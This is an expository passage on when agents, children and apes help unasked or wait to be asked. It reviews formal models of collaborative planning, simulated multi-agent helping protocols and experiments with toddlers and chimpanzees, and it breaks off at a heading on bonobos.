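In Grosz and Kraus's model, Kate's intention that Dan be able to make lasagna first produces a *potential intention*, an action such as buying eggs that she would like to take on but has not yet weighed against her other commitments. She then checks for conflicts. A basic axiom of the model forbids an agent to hold two intentions that it believes conflict, whether they are intentions to act or intentions-that. For example, Kate cannot intend to play basketball at seven while intending that she and Dan cook together at seven. If buying eggs would make her miss an appointment, she has to give up one or the other. If she finds no conflict, the potential intention can become a real one, even if there is a conflict she does not know about.

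Three further axioms determine which helpful acts she considers.

Under one of Grosz and Kraus's rules, if Kate intends that something be the case, does not believe that it is, and believes she can do something to bring it about, she considers doing it. In their example, Dan may not be able to cook because he has to collect his child from child care, so Kate considers collecting the child.

Another deals with help through a third person. If Kate believes that phoning Jon would lead him to collect the child, and that Dan could then cook, she considers phoning Jon.

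Neither of these axioms applies when Dan can manage alone. If he could perfectly well walk to the shop, his lasagna faces no obstacle, and Kate needs some other reason to save him the walk. The remaining axiom provides it by comparing costs. It requires that:

- Kate and Dan have a shared plan for dinner, and Dan is making the lasagna as part of it;
- Kate intends that he be able to make it;
- she believes that she can do the favour;
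- the favour saves her enough.

The last condition has the form

C(without the favour) − C(with the favour) > econ(c)

C is the cost to Kate of the whole dinner, and c is the cost to her of the favour itself. The function econ sets how large the saving must be relative to the effort, and Grosz and Kraus leave its value to the designer. If all the conditions hold, Kate adopts a potential intention to do the favour, but not yet a full intention, because the comparison leaves out everything else she might do with her time.

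Both sides of the formula count only the helper's own costs. Grosz and Kraus acknowledge in a footnote that a rule that also counted savings to others would assume a more charitable helper, but say they chose theirs because it is more straightforward.

They give a parallel axiom for contracts, under which Dan considers picking up ingredients for Tony, whom he has hired to make the noodles, if doing so would make the lasagna cheaper for Dan. The axiom covers only help from the client to the contractor.

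### The price of a dozen eggs

Suppose a trip to the shop would take Dan 20 minutes, while stopping there on her errand would take Kate 5. A phone call would take each of them one minute. The eggs cost the same whoever buys them. The possible outcomes, in minutes, are as follows.

| What happens | Dan | Kate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan buys the eggs | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Kate phones, then buys them | 1 | 6 | 7 |
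| Kate buys them without a word and is back before Dan leaves | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Kate buys them without a word, and Dan buys some too | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Dan no longer needs eggs, and Kate buys them without a word | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Dan no longer needs eggs, and Kate phones and finds out | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If Kate phones and buys the eggs, the pair save 13 minutes compared with Dan going. If she skips the call, they save 15, but only if Dan stays at home. If he goes too, they spend 25 minutes and have twice the eggs they need, which is worse than if she had never noticed the empty box. The two-minute call would have saved them 18 minutes in that case, but only 3 if Dan had stopped needing eggs. Whether Kate should call therefore depends on how likely each mishap is, and researchers have since studied this question with simulated teams.

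Both mishaps can happen to partners who are following the theory correctly. Grosz and Hunsberger let an agent that has sole charge of a task change its plan for that task without consulting anyone. If Kate and Dan agreed only that he would make a main course, he can switch from lasagna to risotto by himself. They don't have to discuss every step, but what Kate knows about his cooking goes out of date. Grosz and Kraus foresee that several agents may consider taking on the same unassigned task, which is how partners can end up buying eggs twice. They leave designers to weigh the time it takes to decide who will act against the effort that agents waste if nobody decides.

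The pair saves 13 minutes, but the axiom counts only Kate's costs. Suppose Dan's trip would hold up the dessert they are making together and leave Kate idle for 15 minutes. Helping takes her 6 minutes, including the call, so she saves 9. If econ requires a saving of at least half the cost of the favour, the threshold is 3 minutes, so she considers buying the eggs.

If Dan instead has an hour to spare and his trip would delay nothing, helping still takes Kate 6 minutes but saves her none, so the condition fails. She does not consider the favour, although it would save the pair 13 minutes. Most people would expect more from a friend they were cooking with. Grosz and Kraus's own example, in which Dan chops an extra onion for Kate's mushroom puffs, has the same difficulty. Unless he counts Kate's time as well as his own, he gains only if the chopping brings the dinner forward or spares him something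 later. The more charitable rule in their footnote would cover both favours.

If Dan cannot leave the house because he has a sauce on the stove, there is a real obstacle to making the lasagna. The axiom about obstacles then applies, so Kate considers buying the eggs without first comparing costs.

### What a request adds

All of these axioms start from what Kate believes about the dinner. The model of Grant, Kraus and Perlis, in *A Logic-Based Model of Intentions for Multi-Agent Subcontracting*, starts from a message. They write a request as

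ATD(t, n, m, a, t′)

where n is the agent asking, m the agent it asks, a the action, t the time of the request and t′ the time for doing a. One time step later, m has a potential intention to do a, simply because n asked.

In their example, a busy traveller asks a software assistant called PAT at 14:30:00 to arrange transport to the airport for 17:00. At 14:30:01 PAT has a potential intention to arrange it, so it looks for a recipe and adopts potential intentions for the steps. If PAT does not believe it can do a step, it asks another agent it believes can. Once each step has an agent that intends to do it, which takes about five minutes in the example, PAT's potential intention becomes a real one. An agent that comes to intend something on another's behalf tells the other agent immediately. It keeps the intention unless somebody tells it to drop the task, a conflicting task takes priority,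 or it finds it can no longer do its part.

Under these rules Kate would not need to know what the eggs were for, or whether buying them saved her anything. Grant and colleagues can leave out these conditions because they assume every agent is cooperative. Their model therefore reintroduces benevolence, but only as a willingness to consider whatever another agent asks for.

A request provides four things that an unprompted helper lacks. It is evidence of need, because Dan would hardly ask for eggs if he had a full box. It gives Kate permission, so she is not meddling in his part of the dinner. It specifies what he wants and when. Once she agrees, they also have a shared record of who is doing what.

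Falcone and Castelfranchi list what such a record contains. After an agreement, the parties mutually believe that the client wants the task done, prefers the other agent to do it and does not intend to do it itself. They also mutually believe that the other agent can do the task, is committed to the client to do it and intends to. The belief that the client will not do the task keeps Kate and Dan from both buying eggs. If Kate offers to buy them and Dan accepts, they end up with the same record, even though she spoke first.

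Without an agreement, one agent may rely on another that does not know it is being relied on. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. If Dan sees eggs on Kate's shopping list and decides not to buy any, he has weakly delegated the task to her. Kate, unaware of this, may cross the eggs off the list without thinking to tell him. Silent help instead leaves the agent being helped uninformed. If Kate takes on a task for Dan without telling him, he does not know that he can stop worrying about it.

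Specifications also vary in how much they leave open. Dan might say "get six eggs from the corner shop", which is close to what Falcone and Castelfranchi call closed delegation, or "sort out the eggs", which is open delegation. The open request can be sensible, because Dan does not know which shops are open or what they have in stock, and Kate will find out when she gets there. Even the detailed request leaves her some choices, such as which eggs to pick.

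### Doing more, or something else, than the partner asked

A helper that understands the purpose of a request may see a better way to serve it. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify an agent's help by how far it departs from what the other agent delegated. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) also includes sub-help in the classification, where the helper does only part of the task. The types are easiest to tell apart with an example, in which Dan has asked Kate to get six eggs from the corner shop.

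| Type of help | What Kate does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Buys six eggs at the corner shop | Dan miscounted and needs eight |
| Sub-help | Buys four | Dan has planned on six |
| Overhelp | Buys the six eggs and makes the noodle dough too | Dan wanted a different dough |
| Critical help | Borrows six eggs from a neighbour | Dan now owes the neighbour a favour |
| Critical overhelp | Brings back fresh noodles from a delicatessen | Dan had promised the guests homemade ones |
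| Hyper-critical help | Brings no eggs, because she remembers that a guest is allergic to them | She has the wrong guest, and Dan cannot make his noodles |

In overhelp, Kate does what Dan asked and also does more of his plan. Dan requested the eggs, and Kate volunteered the dough. In critical help, she gets him the result he wanted in a different way. Critical overhelp combines the two, since she gives him finished noodles by a method he had not planned. In hyper-critical help, she sets aside the request for the sake of something Dan cares about but did not consider.

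Each type of help requires Kate to know different things about Dan. To help literally, she needs only his words. To make the dough, she has to know the next step of his plan, and to bring noodles instead of eggs, she has to know what the eggs are for. To refuse to bring eggs because of an allergy, she has to judge interests he never mentioned. Any of these inferences could be wrong, and a mistake can leave him worse off than literal help would have. If Kate brings six eggs when he needs eight, he is two short, but if she brings none because she has mixed up the guests, he has no noodles.

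Falcone and Castelfranchi nevertheless regard this kind of initiative as necessary. The delegating agent often has incomplete or mistaken beliefs, so what it asks for may be impossible, useless or harmful to its other goals. A helper that only obeyed would carry out the mistake. But the more freely a helper solves problems for itself, the more likely it is to deliver something the delegating agent did not expect. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting disputes collaborative conflicts, because they come from the helper's wish to help better, not from selfishness or a misheard request.

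Kate can also propose a change before she makes it. She can call Dan from the shop about the allergic guest, which takes each of them a minute, and he may know that the guest has cancelled.

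## Asking against offering in simulated teams

From about 2001 to 2015, computer scientists used small teams of programs that played board games to study choices like whether Kate should phone Dan before buying his eggs. The programs followed hand-written rules, unlike today's language-model agents.

The designer of a game sets the team's reward for success, how often problems occur and the penalty for sending a message. A researcher can then replay the same boards and change only the rule for helping, so any consistent difference in score comes from that rule. But the scores cannot show how often real partners need help or how much an interruption bothers them.

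### Volunteering from a shared plan

The earliest of these teams inferred a partner's needs from a shared plan and volunteered help. In *Toward Scalable and Proactive Multi-Agent Teams*, Yen, Yin and colleagues proposed that agents should volunteer some kinds of information and wait to be asked for others. An agent should pass on what it learns if the information rarely changes but its partners often need it. Partners should ask for information that changes often but that they rarely need, because most volunteered updates would go unused.

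Yen and colleagues had an agent volunteer a fact when it knew the fact, believed a partner did not, and believed the partner needed the fact to reach a goal. To check the last condition, the agent had to know what the partner was doing, so Yen and colleagues gave every agent the same correct description of the team's plans and roles.

They tested the rule in Wumpus World, a grid of caves containing monsters, pits and gold. A carrier looked for monsters and a fighter shot them. Added up over five maps, the results were:

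| Team | Monsters killed | Arrows used | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier volunteers what the fighter needs | 19 | 19 | 40 |
| Both broadcast every new fact | 21 | 36 | 946 |
| No shared plan, no messages | 15 | 68 | 0 |

A fighter needed only one arrow when it knew where a monster was, but without a partner's information it had to guess which way to shoot. Five maps are too few to show a real difference between 19 kills and 21, but the reduction in messages is clear. None of these three teams relied on asking, so the test supports choosing carefully what to volunteer but doesn't show that volunteering is better than asking.

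Cao, Volz and colleagues (2005), in *On Proactive Helping Behaviors In Teamwork*, extended the idea from facts to actions. Without waiting for a request, their agents could take over a goal that a partner had failed to reach, or bring about a condition that a partner's next step required. Before the game, a program listed every condition that could hold up a step in the plan. During the game, each agent crossed off the conditions that someone's current plan would meet and asked the partners concerned for details about the rest.

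On their map, 25 of 60 pieces of gold were out of reach until somebody killed a monster. Without unprompted help, the team collected 35 pieces on average, all the gold it could reach. With unprompted help, the fighter killed monsters it noticed in the carrier's way, and the team collected 54. The agents exchanged about 1,500 extra messages to identify these needs, or roughly 80 for each extra piece of gold.

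The fighter's own plan was to wander at random, so helping did not interrupt any useful work. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how helping can set back the helper's own work. They also report that the fighter sometimes went on to kill a monster after the carrier had given up waiting for the gold behind it. Once the fighter had found a need, it did not check whether its help was still needed.

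### A tree of possible recipes

In *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning*, Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) addressed the cost of helping and the helper's uncertainty. They objected that earlier rules for volunteering information, including a set by Xiaocong Fan, Yen and Volz, ignored the cost of messages. They also wanted a helper to be able to act on a guess about its partner's plan.

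They record such guesses in a probabilistic recipe tree. The top of the tree is the whole action, such as making dinner, and the bottom consists of steps that an agent can carry out directly. Each node in between is either an AND node, which is an action whose branches all have to be done, or an OR node, which is a choice between recipes with a probability on each branch.

In their example, "make dinner" is an AND node with branches for the appetizer and the main course. The appetizer is an OR node: the cook makes mushroom puffs with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise makes a lettuce salad or a tomato salad. Combined with the choice of main courses, this gives nine possible dinners. Mushroom puffs followed by chicken with tomato sauce has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

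An agent can work out from the tree what a plan is worth to the group. For an AND node, it multiplies the branches' chances of success and adds up their costs. For an OR node, it takes the weighted average of the chances and averages the costs. The plan's worth is the expected value of what the group achieves minus the expected cost.

The tree also keeps the calculation manageable. Suppose every action has three possible recipes of two steps each, and the dinner breaks down through four levels. A list of all complete recipes would have on the order of 3¹⁶ (43 million) entries, while the tree has on the order of 6⁴ (about 1,300) nodes.

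Kamar and colleagues' agents use the tree in three rules:

- **Helpful act.** The agent adds the act to its tree for the joint plan, and does it if the plan's expected worth rises after paying for the act.
- **Informing.** The agent predicts how a partner would change its recipe on learning a fact, and passes the fact on if the expected gain is greater than the cost of the message.
- **Asking.** The agent considers each answer it might get, works out how much it would gain by changing its own recipe, and weights the gains by how likely the answers are. It asks if the total is greater than the cost of asking.

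All three rules count the whole group's payoff, so a saving for Dan is enough reason for Kate to buy his eggs, which it was not under Grosz and Kraus's cost axiom.

### Should Dan tell Kate about the allergy?

Suppose Dan learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. He thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Kate is making mushroom puffs and a 0.3 chance that she is making a salad. A dinner that every guest can eat is worth 100 points to the pair, and one with a spoiled appetizer is worth 40. To tell Kate, Dan has to leave his sauce, which costs 10 points. (Kamar and colleagues use a similar story but put no figures on it.)

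If Dan says nothing, the dinner's expected value is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58. If he tells her, she can make a salad instead, so it is 100. The expected gain is 42 points for a cost of 10, and he should tell her. More generally, with p for the chance that she is using mushrooms, he should speak up when

60p > 10

or when p is more than one in six. If the sauce would burn while he was away, at a cost of 50 points, he should stay at the stove, because even 42 points would not cover the loss.

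Kate could also ask. She knows that she is making puffs, so she is unsure only about the guests. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that one of them cannot eat mushrooms, asking gains her an expected 0.05 × 60 = 3 points. This is less than the 10 points she loses by asking, so she should not ask.

Dan knows about the allergy but is unsure of the recipe, while Kate knows the recipe but has no reason to suspect an allergy. Telling works well when the teammate with the information can guess who needs it, and asking works well when the teammate who needs it has some reason to think it exists.

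Dan can also use the helpful-act rule. Suppose nobody is allergic, but he sees that the mushrooms have run out and Kate would find out too late to make anything else. He could use 20 points to fetch some, for an expected net gain of 22, or 10 points to tell her, for an expected net gain of 32. Each option passes its own test, so the rules don't determine which he should take, but Dan can compare the gains and choose to tell her.

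### When telling beat asking

Kamar and colleagues tested their rules in Colored Trails, a game that researchers use to study decisions in groups. Players move across a board of coloured squares towards goals, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. In this version, some squares could turn into traps. Only one player, the observer, could see the traps, but it could not see its partner's chips. Reaching the main goal earned 100 points and a lesser one earned 10, and each player's score depended partly on the other's.

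The observer could give its partner a chip or tell it where the traps were, and the partner could ask about the traps. Each of these actions took points off the score. Kamar and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 games.

When observers knew their partner's chips, those that used the helpful-act rule scored significantly higher than those that gave away a random chip or gave nothing. When they didn't know the partner's chips, the rule scored no better than giving nothing at any cost of helping except 30.

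In the second set of experiments, which concerned information, Kamar and colleagues varied the cost of a message, how well the observer knew its partner's chips, and how uncertain the partner was about traps. They compared teams that used the informing rule or the asking rule with teams that always shared trap positions and teams that never communicated.

| | Traps fairly predictable | Traps very uncertain |
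|---|---|---|
| Observer knows its partner's chips well | Telling did best or tied | Telling and asking did about equally well |
| Observer knows them poorly | Telling did better than asking | Asking did best or tied |

An observer that knows its partner's chips can, like Dan, tell which traps lie on the partner's likely route. A partner that expects no changes, like Kate, does not think to ask and can walk into a trap that a volunteered message would have revealed. If traps are very uncertain, the partner knows it needs to ask, and it knows its own route, which the observer can only guess. Kamar and colleagues add that asking helps only if the partner judges the uncertainty correctly; a partner that expects too many changes will keep asking needlessly.

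The main comparison applied the same penalty to asking as to telling, although asking takes both a question and an answer. Asking would therefore do less well than these results suggest in a team that is penalized for every message. Kamar and colleagues conclude that their rules beat methods that do not weigh probabilities, but the only such methods they tested for sharing information were always telling and never telling. They did not test the more selective approach of Yen and colleagues.

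### Letting both partners decide

In all of Kamar and colleagues' rules, one agent makes the decision from its own beliefs. Jernej Polajnar's group at the University of Northern British Columbia designed the Mutual Assistance Protocol, in which both agents contribute to the decision. Nalbandyan (2011), in *A Mutual Assistance Protocol for Agent Teamwork*, argued that any agent that plans its own work must already be able to judge how a change to its plan would affect the team. It may not be able to judge this for a teammate's plan. The agent receiving help should therefore estimate what the team would gain, and the agent giving it should estimate what the team would lose. They go ahead only if the gain is greater.

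Nalbandyan tested this in a variant of Colored Trails with eight agents on a board of 100 squares. Each agent had its own goal, a limited budget and its own price for each of six colours, three of which were expensive for it. An agent could pay for a teammate's next move at its own price plus a fixed overhead. Squares changed colour at random, so a route could become unaffordable.

The comparison included two one-sided methods. In one, the agent in need estimated every teammate's costs, picked out those that could help and asked them. In the other, each potential helper estimated its teammates' needs and offered help, and the recipient accepted without checking. If three teammates turn out to be suitable helpers, and a broadcast takes seven separate messages, one successful act of help requires:

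| Who judges whether help is worthwhile | Estimates of gain or loss | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in need | 8 | 7 |
| The potential helpers | 14 | 4 |
| Both, each for its own plan | 8 | 11 |

Offering help takes fewer messages than asking for it but more computation, since every potential helper has to estimate the gain and the loss. The helpers repeat these estimates as the board changes, even if nobody needs help.

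Across 60,000 simulated games per setting, the joint method scored highest unless the agents knew each other's prices almost perfectly. Its score did not depend on this knowledge, because no agent had to guess another's prices. With near-perfect knowledge, the method in which the agent in need decided could do slightly better. The method in which helpers decided could too, but only if messages were expensive and estimates cheap. When estimates were expensive, teams in which helpers decided scored lower than teams that never helped.

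The joint method's advantage over the others grew as squares changed colour more often. With no changes, all the methods scored the same, because agents in this simulation looked for help only after a change. Nalbandyan points out that a real team would need many messages to maintain near-perfect knowledge. The simulation gave agents this knowledge without any messages, which favours the one-sided methods.

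### Who should speak first

If both partners have a say, either can still start the conversation. Malek Akhlagh (2015), in *An Interaction Protocol for Bidirectional Deliberation on Direct Help in Agent Teamwork*, compared versions of the protocol that begin with a request and with an offer. In both, an agent decides whether to speak by calculating its "wellbeing":

W = (R − E) / ((ℓ + 1) × c)

R is the agent's remaining budget, E the expected cost of the rest of its route, ℓ the number of moves left and c the agent's average cost per move. An agent with 900 points, four moves left, an expected cost of 800 and an average cost of 200 has a wellbeing of 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. If squares change colour and the expected cost rises to 1,200, the agent's wellbeing drops to −0.3.

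In the requester-initiated version, an agent broadcasts a request if it cannot afford its next move, if its wellbeing is low and the move is not cheap, or if the move is very expensive. In the helper-initiated version, an agent with high wellbeing broadcasts a list of the colours it could pay for cheaply, without needing to know who is in trouble.

| Step | Starting with a request | Starting with an offer |
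|---|---|---|
| Opening broadcast | The agent in need names its next move and the team's gain if somebody else pays | The agent with resources to spare lists moves it could pay for and the team's loss for each |
| Reply | Each teammate works out the loss from helping, and bids if the gain is greater | Each teammate whose next move is on the list works out the gain, and bids if it is greater than the loss |
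| Choice | The agent in need confirms the bid with the largest net gain | The agent that made the offer confirms the bid with the largest net gain |

In Malek Akhlagh's game, an agent earned 2,000 points for reaching its goal, or 100 for each move it had made if it got stuck. Suppose Ann is stuck after four moves, and would reach her goal if a teammate paid for the next one. The team would gain 2,000 − 400 = 1,600 points, leaving aside a small adjustment for how close each agent is to its goal. If Ben paid, he would run out of money after nine moves and score 900 instead of 2,000, a loss of 1,100, so he would bid the team's net gain of 500. Cleo could pay and still reach her goal, so she would bid 1,600, and Ann would choose her.

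Nalbandyan and colleagues found that each version did well where the other did badly. Malek Akhlagh later confirmed this with slightly improved versions, in which an agent could give and receive help at the same time. Each score was an average over 10,000 games.

Starting with an offer scored higher than starting with a request when squares seldom changed colour and budgets were large, but fell behind as changes became more frequent. Starting with a request also scored higher when messages cost little, but its score dropped more as message costs rose. In one test with frequent changes, low message costs and small starting budgets, requests scored clearly higher, but the difference disappeared as the starting budgets grew.

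Malek Akhlagh attributes the pattern to the agents' wellbeing. When squares change often or budgets are small, few agents have high enough wellbeing to offer help, so offers become rare just when the team needs them. Requests become more frequent, which keeps help coming, but each request uses up resources, and the agents that send the most requests have the least to spare. If a broadcast uses as many points as seven separate messages, one request takes 63 points at 9 points per message and 210 at 30, compared with a standard budget of 160 points for each move. Offers come from agents with resources to spare, and the team spends less on them as its resources shrink.

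### Settling offers and requests together

A combined version lets agents both request and offer help. Agents send all their offers first. An agent that needs help then looks through them and broadcasts a request only if no offer suits it. Malek Akhlagh chose this order because agents would otherwise spend resources requesting help that another agent was about to offer.

Each agent then decides which messages to answer, depending on what it has sent:

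| What the agent has sent | What it may bid on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Offers and requests | It may be able to use help, give it, or both |
| A request only | Requests | It has already found that no offer suits it |
| An offer only | Offers | Agents that sent requests have already passed over its offer |
| An offer and a request | Nothing | Both of the reasons above apply |

Finally, agents that sent offers or requests confirm the best bids they received. An agent that sent both may confirm one bid for its offer and one for its request, in which case it helps another agent with a move and also receives help with its own.

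Under mid-range conditions, the combined version averaged 14,547 of the 16,000 points that eight agents would earn if all reached their goals. It outscored both simpler versions in most conditions. However, starting with an offer did best when changes were rare and budgets large, and starting with a request did best when messages used few resources, especially if changes were frequent or budgets small. In these cases, one half of the combined version added little but still required messages.

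The best wellbeing thresholds also changed when agents could both ask and offer. The team did best with a threshold of about −0.2 when agents could only ask, and about 0.4 when they could only offer. When they could do both, the best thresholds were −0.8 for asking and 0.6 for offering, so agents waited until they were in worse trouble before asking and better off before offering. This is plausible because an agent that can rely on partners to offer has less reason to ask early, and one that can rely on them to ask has less reason to offer.

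### A common score, honest reports and known prices

The agents in these games all try to raise a common score. Ben would give up his own goal if no better bid came in, because the team would still gain 500 points. If he cared more about his own 2,000 points, he would give up the goal only in return for something or if he expected a favour later. Kamar and colleagues left teams of self-interested agents for future work.

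The protocol also depends on honest reports. Ann's teammates accept her statement that help would gain the team 1,600 points, because only she can calculate the figure. If she said 3,000, she could get help ahead of a teammate who needed it more. Even honest estimates have to be on the same scale. If Ann consistently overrates her own part of the work, she will get help too often.

The agents also know, or can estimate, the penalty for each action and the value of success, whereas Dan would have to guess them in the kitchen. The case for telling Kate about the allergy assumed that saving the appetizer was worth 60 points. If the guest would happily skip it, saving it might be worth only 12, and telling her would gain an expected 8.4 points, too few to justify leaving the stove. The scores also include no penalty for help that annoys the recipient. A useless chip loses the team a few points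 but never annoys the player who receives it.

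## Experiments with children, apes and adults

To study how people and apes help, psychologists stage a small problem, such as a dropped pen, in front of a possible helper. They keep the problem the same and vary the cues. The person in need may ask for the pen, reach for it, or keep working without noticing that it has fallen.

### Dropped pens and closed cabinets

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, staged ten mishaps for 24 infants aged 18 months, who could hardly talk yet. In one, a man they had just met dropped a marker pen and could not reach it. In another, he tried to put magazines away with his hands full and bumped into the closed doors of the cabinet. He never asked for help, but he gave stronger cues the longer an infant waited:

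| Seconds after the mishap | What the man did |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Looked only at the object |
| 11–20 | Looked back and forth between the object and the infant |
| 21–30 | Also named the problem, for example "My marker!" |

Each mishap had a control version in which much the same thing happened but the man had no problem. For example, he threw the pen down on purpose, or bumped into the cabinet while lifting the magazines on top of it. For every task, 12 infants saw the mishap and the other 12 saw the control.

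In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem. All but two helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helpful acts came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or said anything.

Infants were less keen to fetch a pen when the man had thrown it away, which suggests that they weren't fetching just for fun or to see things back in their place. *The Development of Altruistic Behavior* (Warneken, 2013) reviews experiments that tested whether toddlers help to earn a reward or to please a parent. Toddlers helped when their parents were out of the room, and when they had to leave an interesting toy to do it. Offering them a toy as a reward did not make them help more, and children who had received rewards for helping later helped less than children who had not.

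These controls do not show how much the infants understood. A man stretching towards a pen gives a strong clue to what he wants, and an infant might finish the action it sees without thinking about his wishes. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) studied 14-month-olds and concluded that there are "striking limits" to what they understand about helping.

### Accidents the adult has not noticed

Kate gets no such clue from an empty egg box, because Dan is not reaching for anything. Warneken (2013), in *Young children proactively remedy unnoticed accidents*, tested a situation closer to hers, in which an adult dropped an object without noticing. Children aged 21 to 31 months, who were busy with something else, helped more often in this case than when the adult dropped the object on purpose. The older children did so more than the younger ones.

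A deliberate drop looks different from an accident, though, so a second experiment showed every child the same accident. Aime, Broesch and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedure and describe it in *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds*. The child watches an adult tidying some cans. One falls, and the adult either picks it up or leaves it on the floor. Later another can rolls off the table while she carries on tidying. The child can judge whether she would want it back only from her earlier behaviour.

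In Warneken's experiment, some children saw an adult pick up the first can. Of these children, 33% picked up at least one later can at 22 months, 50% at 25 months and 75% at 28 months. From 25 months, children picked up a can only if the adult had shown that she wanted it.

Aime and colleagues tested 19 children aged two to five in villages on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. Ten of the children had seen an adult retrieve her can, and five of them helped her at least once, four by returning cans and one by pointing. The other nine had seen her leave it, and none of them helped. She then dropped a crayon. With the first group she reached for it, and eight of the ten children gave it back. With the second group she made no attempt to get it, and none of the children did anything.

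Five children in ten helped when the adult had not noticed an accident, and eight in ten helped when she visibly reached for a crayon, but the visible cues may not explain the difference. Each unnoticed accident gave the child less than five seconds to act, while the adult reached for the crayon for longer than that. The crayon task also always came second, when the children had spent more time playing with her. With so few children, it is safer to conclude that some toddlers help without any cue from the person in need.

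It is harder to say why they do. Children who saw the adult pick up a can may have copied her. Aime and colleagues think this unlikely, because toddlers help in many ways that nobody has just shown them. The child who pointed at the can, for instance, was not copying anything. The researchers accept that their experiment does not rule out some other motives. A child might have adopted the adult's goal as its own, or wanted her company.

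Infants sometimes volunteer information even earlier. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2013), in *One-year-olds warn others about negative action outcomes*, tested 84 infants aged 12 or 18 months. The infants saw someone hide an unpleasant object in an adult's way, and they pointed it out to her. They did so significantly less if she had also seen it put there, or if the object was a nice one. This pattern resembles Yen and colleagues' rule for volunteering facts in simulated teams.

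### Upbringing

How readily infants help without being asked depends partly on where they grow up. In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) followed 273 infants in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the north of England. When the infants were 16 months old, their mothers asked them to put three objects in a box. At 16 and 22 months, the infants saw an experimenter drop cups and a bottle and reach for them.

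The English infants put the most objects away when their mothers asked, but the rural Ugandan infants returned the most dropped objects to the experimenter. Infants' compliance with requests is therefore a poor predictor of how much they help unasked, at least when comparing one place with another. Within each place, however, infants whose mothers asked more insistently put away more objects and returned more dropped ones.

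The two tasks differed in more than the request, since one involved the infant's mother and a tidying game and the other a near-stranger with a problem. Vreden and colleagues call help in the second task spontaneous, but the experimenter said "oops" or "eh", reached with audible effort and, after 15 seconds, began looking at the infant. On Kendrick and Drew's scale, this behaviour would fall well towards the request end. The infants who did best on this task were not necessarily the ones who would notice a need that nobody had signalled, such as an empty egg box.

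### Chimpanzees that wait to be asked

Warneken and Tomasello also gave versions of their tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees. A caretaker the chimpanzees knew well played the person in need. All three fetched things she was reaching for. Annet did so nine times and Alex five, and neither fetched anything in the control versions. Alexandra fetched things ten times, compared with three in the controls. None reliably helped with problems like the closed cabinet, even in two further tasks designed to make the difficulty obvious. Warneken and Tomasello suggested that chimpanzees are willing to help but often cannot tell what somebody needs.

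In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put two chimpanzees in neighbouring booths with transparent walls and a hole between them. One needed a stick to pull in a carton of juice, and the other needed a straw to drink from a carton. Each had the tool the other needed. Three of the six pairs were mothers with their young, and three were unrelated females.

A tool went from one chimpanzee to the other in 59% of trials. This almost never happened when each already had the right tool, so they were not passing things through the hole for fun. Of the 170 transfers, 75% followed a request, such as an arm through the hole, a scream or a bang on the panel. In 11%, the partner took the tool and the owner let it go. The owner gave the tool unprompted in only 15%. Chimpanzees got the tool in 82% of the trials in which they asked for it, and in 23% of those in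 which they did not.

Chimpanzees were only slightly more likely to volunteer a tool when they saw a partner struggling. In 47 trials, the chimpanzee with the stick saw its partner trying to reach the juice without one, and it volunteered the stick in seven (15%). Across all 288 trials, chimpanzees volunteered a tool in 25 (9%).

Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka, in *Chimpanzees’ flexible targeted helping based on an understanding of conspecifics’ goals* (2012), tested whether five chimpanzees understood what they saw a partner trying to do. Each helper had a tray of seven objects, including a stick and a straw. When the helpers could see the partner's booth, they offered an object in 91% of trials, and four of the five chose between the stick and the straw according to the partner's task. When an opaque panel blocked the view, they still offered objects, but all except one stopped matching the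 tool to the task. Ayumu, a young male, stood up, looked through a hole and then picked the right tool.

These chimpanzees could work out what a partner needed, yet 90% of their offers in the first round followed a request. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that failing to understand a partner's goal cannot fully explain why chimpanzees seldom volunteer help. A chimpanzee's outstretched arm prompted its partner to help but, unlike most human requests, did not convey which tool was needed, so the partner had to look to find out.

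The experiment does not show when the helpers realized that help was needed. They may have known all along and waited, or they may have looked carefully at the other booth only once an arm came through the hole. The seven voluntary transfers in 47 trials count against the second explanation, since those chimpanzees had already turned to watch.

A chimpanzee might also hand over a tool to stop the begging. Among the unrelated females, the lower-ranking animal gave the tool in 36 of 48 transfers, nearly always after the higher-ranking one had asked. This looks more like giving way than kindness. But the higher-ranking animals gave tools 12 times without being asked, and mothers and their young gave to each other about equally often. Choosing the right tool does not show whether a chimpanzee gave it out of kindness, because the right tool would also stop the begging fastest.

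Other researchers had less success with a similar experiment, reported in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* (2021). Only one of six chimpanzees passed its partner any tools, even though the partners begged about as much as the bonobos did. Female bonobos did pass tools, more often when their partner begged, but they picked tools at random until one worked.

Researchers also dispute whether chimpanzees mean to help at all. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, tested two groups of chimpanzees with a device that let a partner reach food in one group and stopped the partner from reaching it in the other. The chimpanzees operated the device regardless, and Tennie and colleagues suggest that apparent kindness in other experiments was a side effect of the animals' interest in the apparatus. Melis, Engelmann and Warneken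 (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, reply that the chimpanzees may not have understood what the device did. Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’*, accept that this is possible for their first experiment but not for their second. Interest in the apparatus would not easily explain Yamamoto and colleagues' results, since their chimpanzees rarely passed tools when nobody needed them.

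### Bonobos and a partner who does not know

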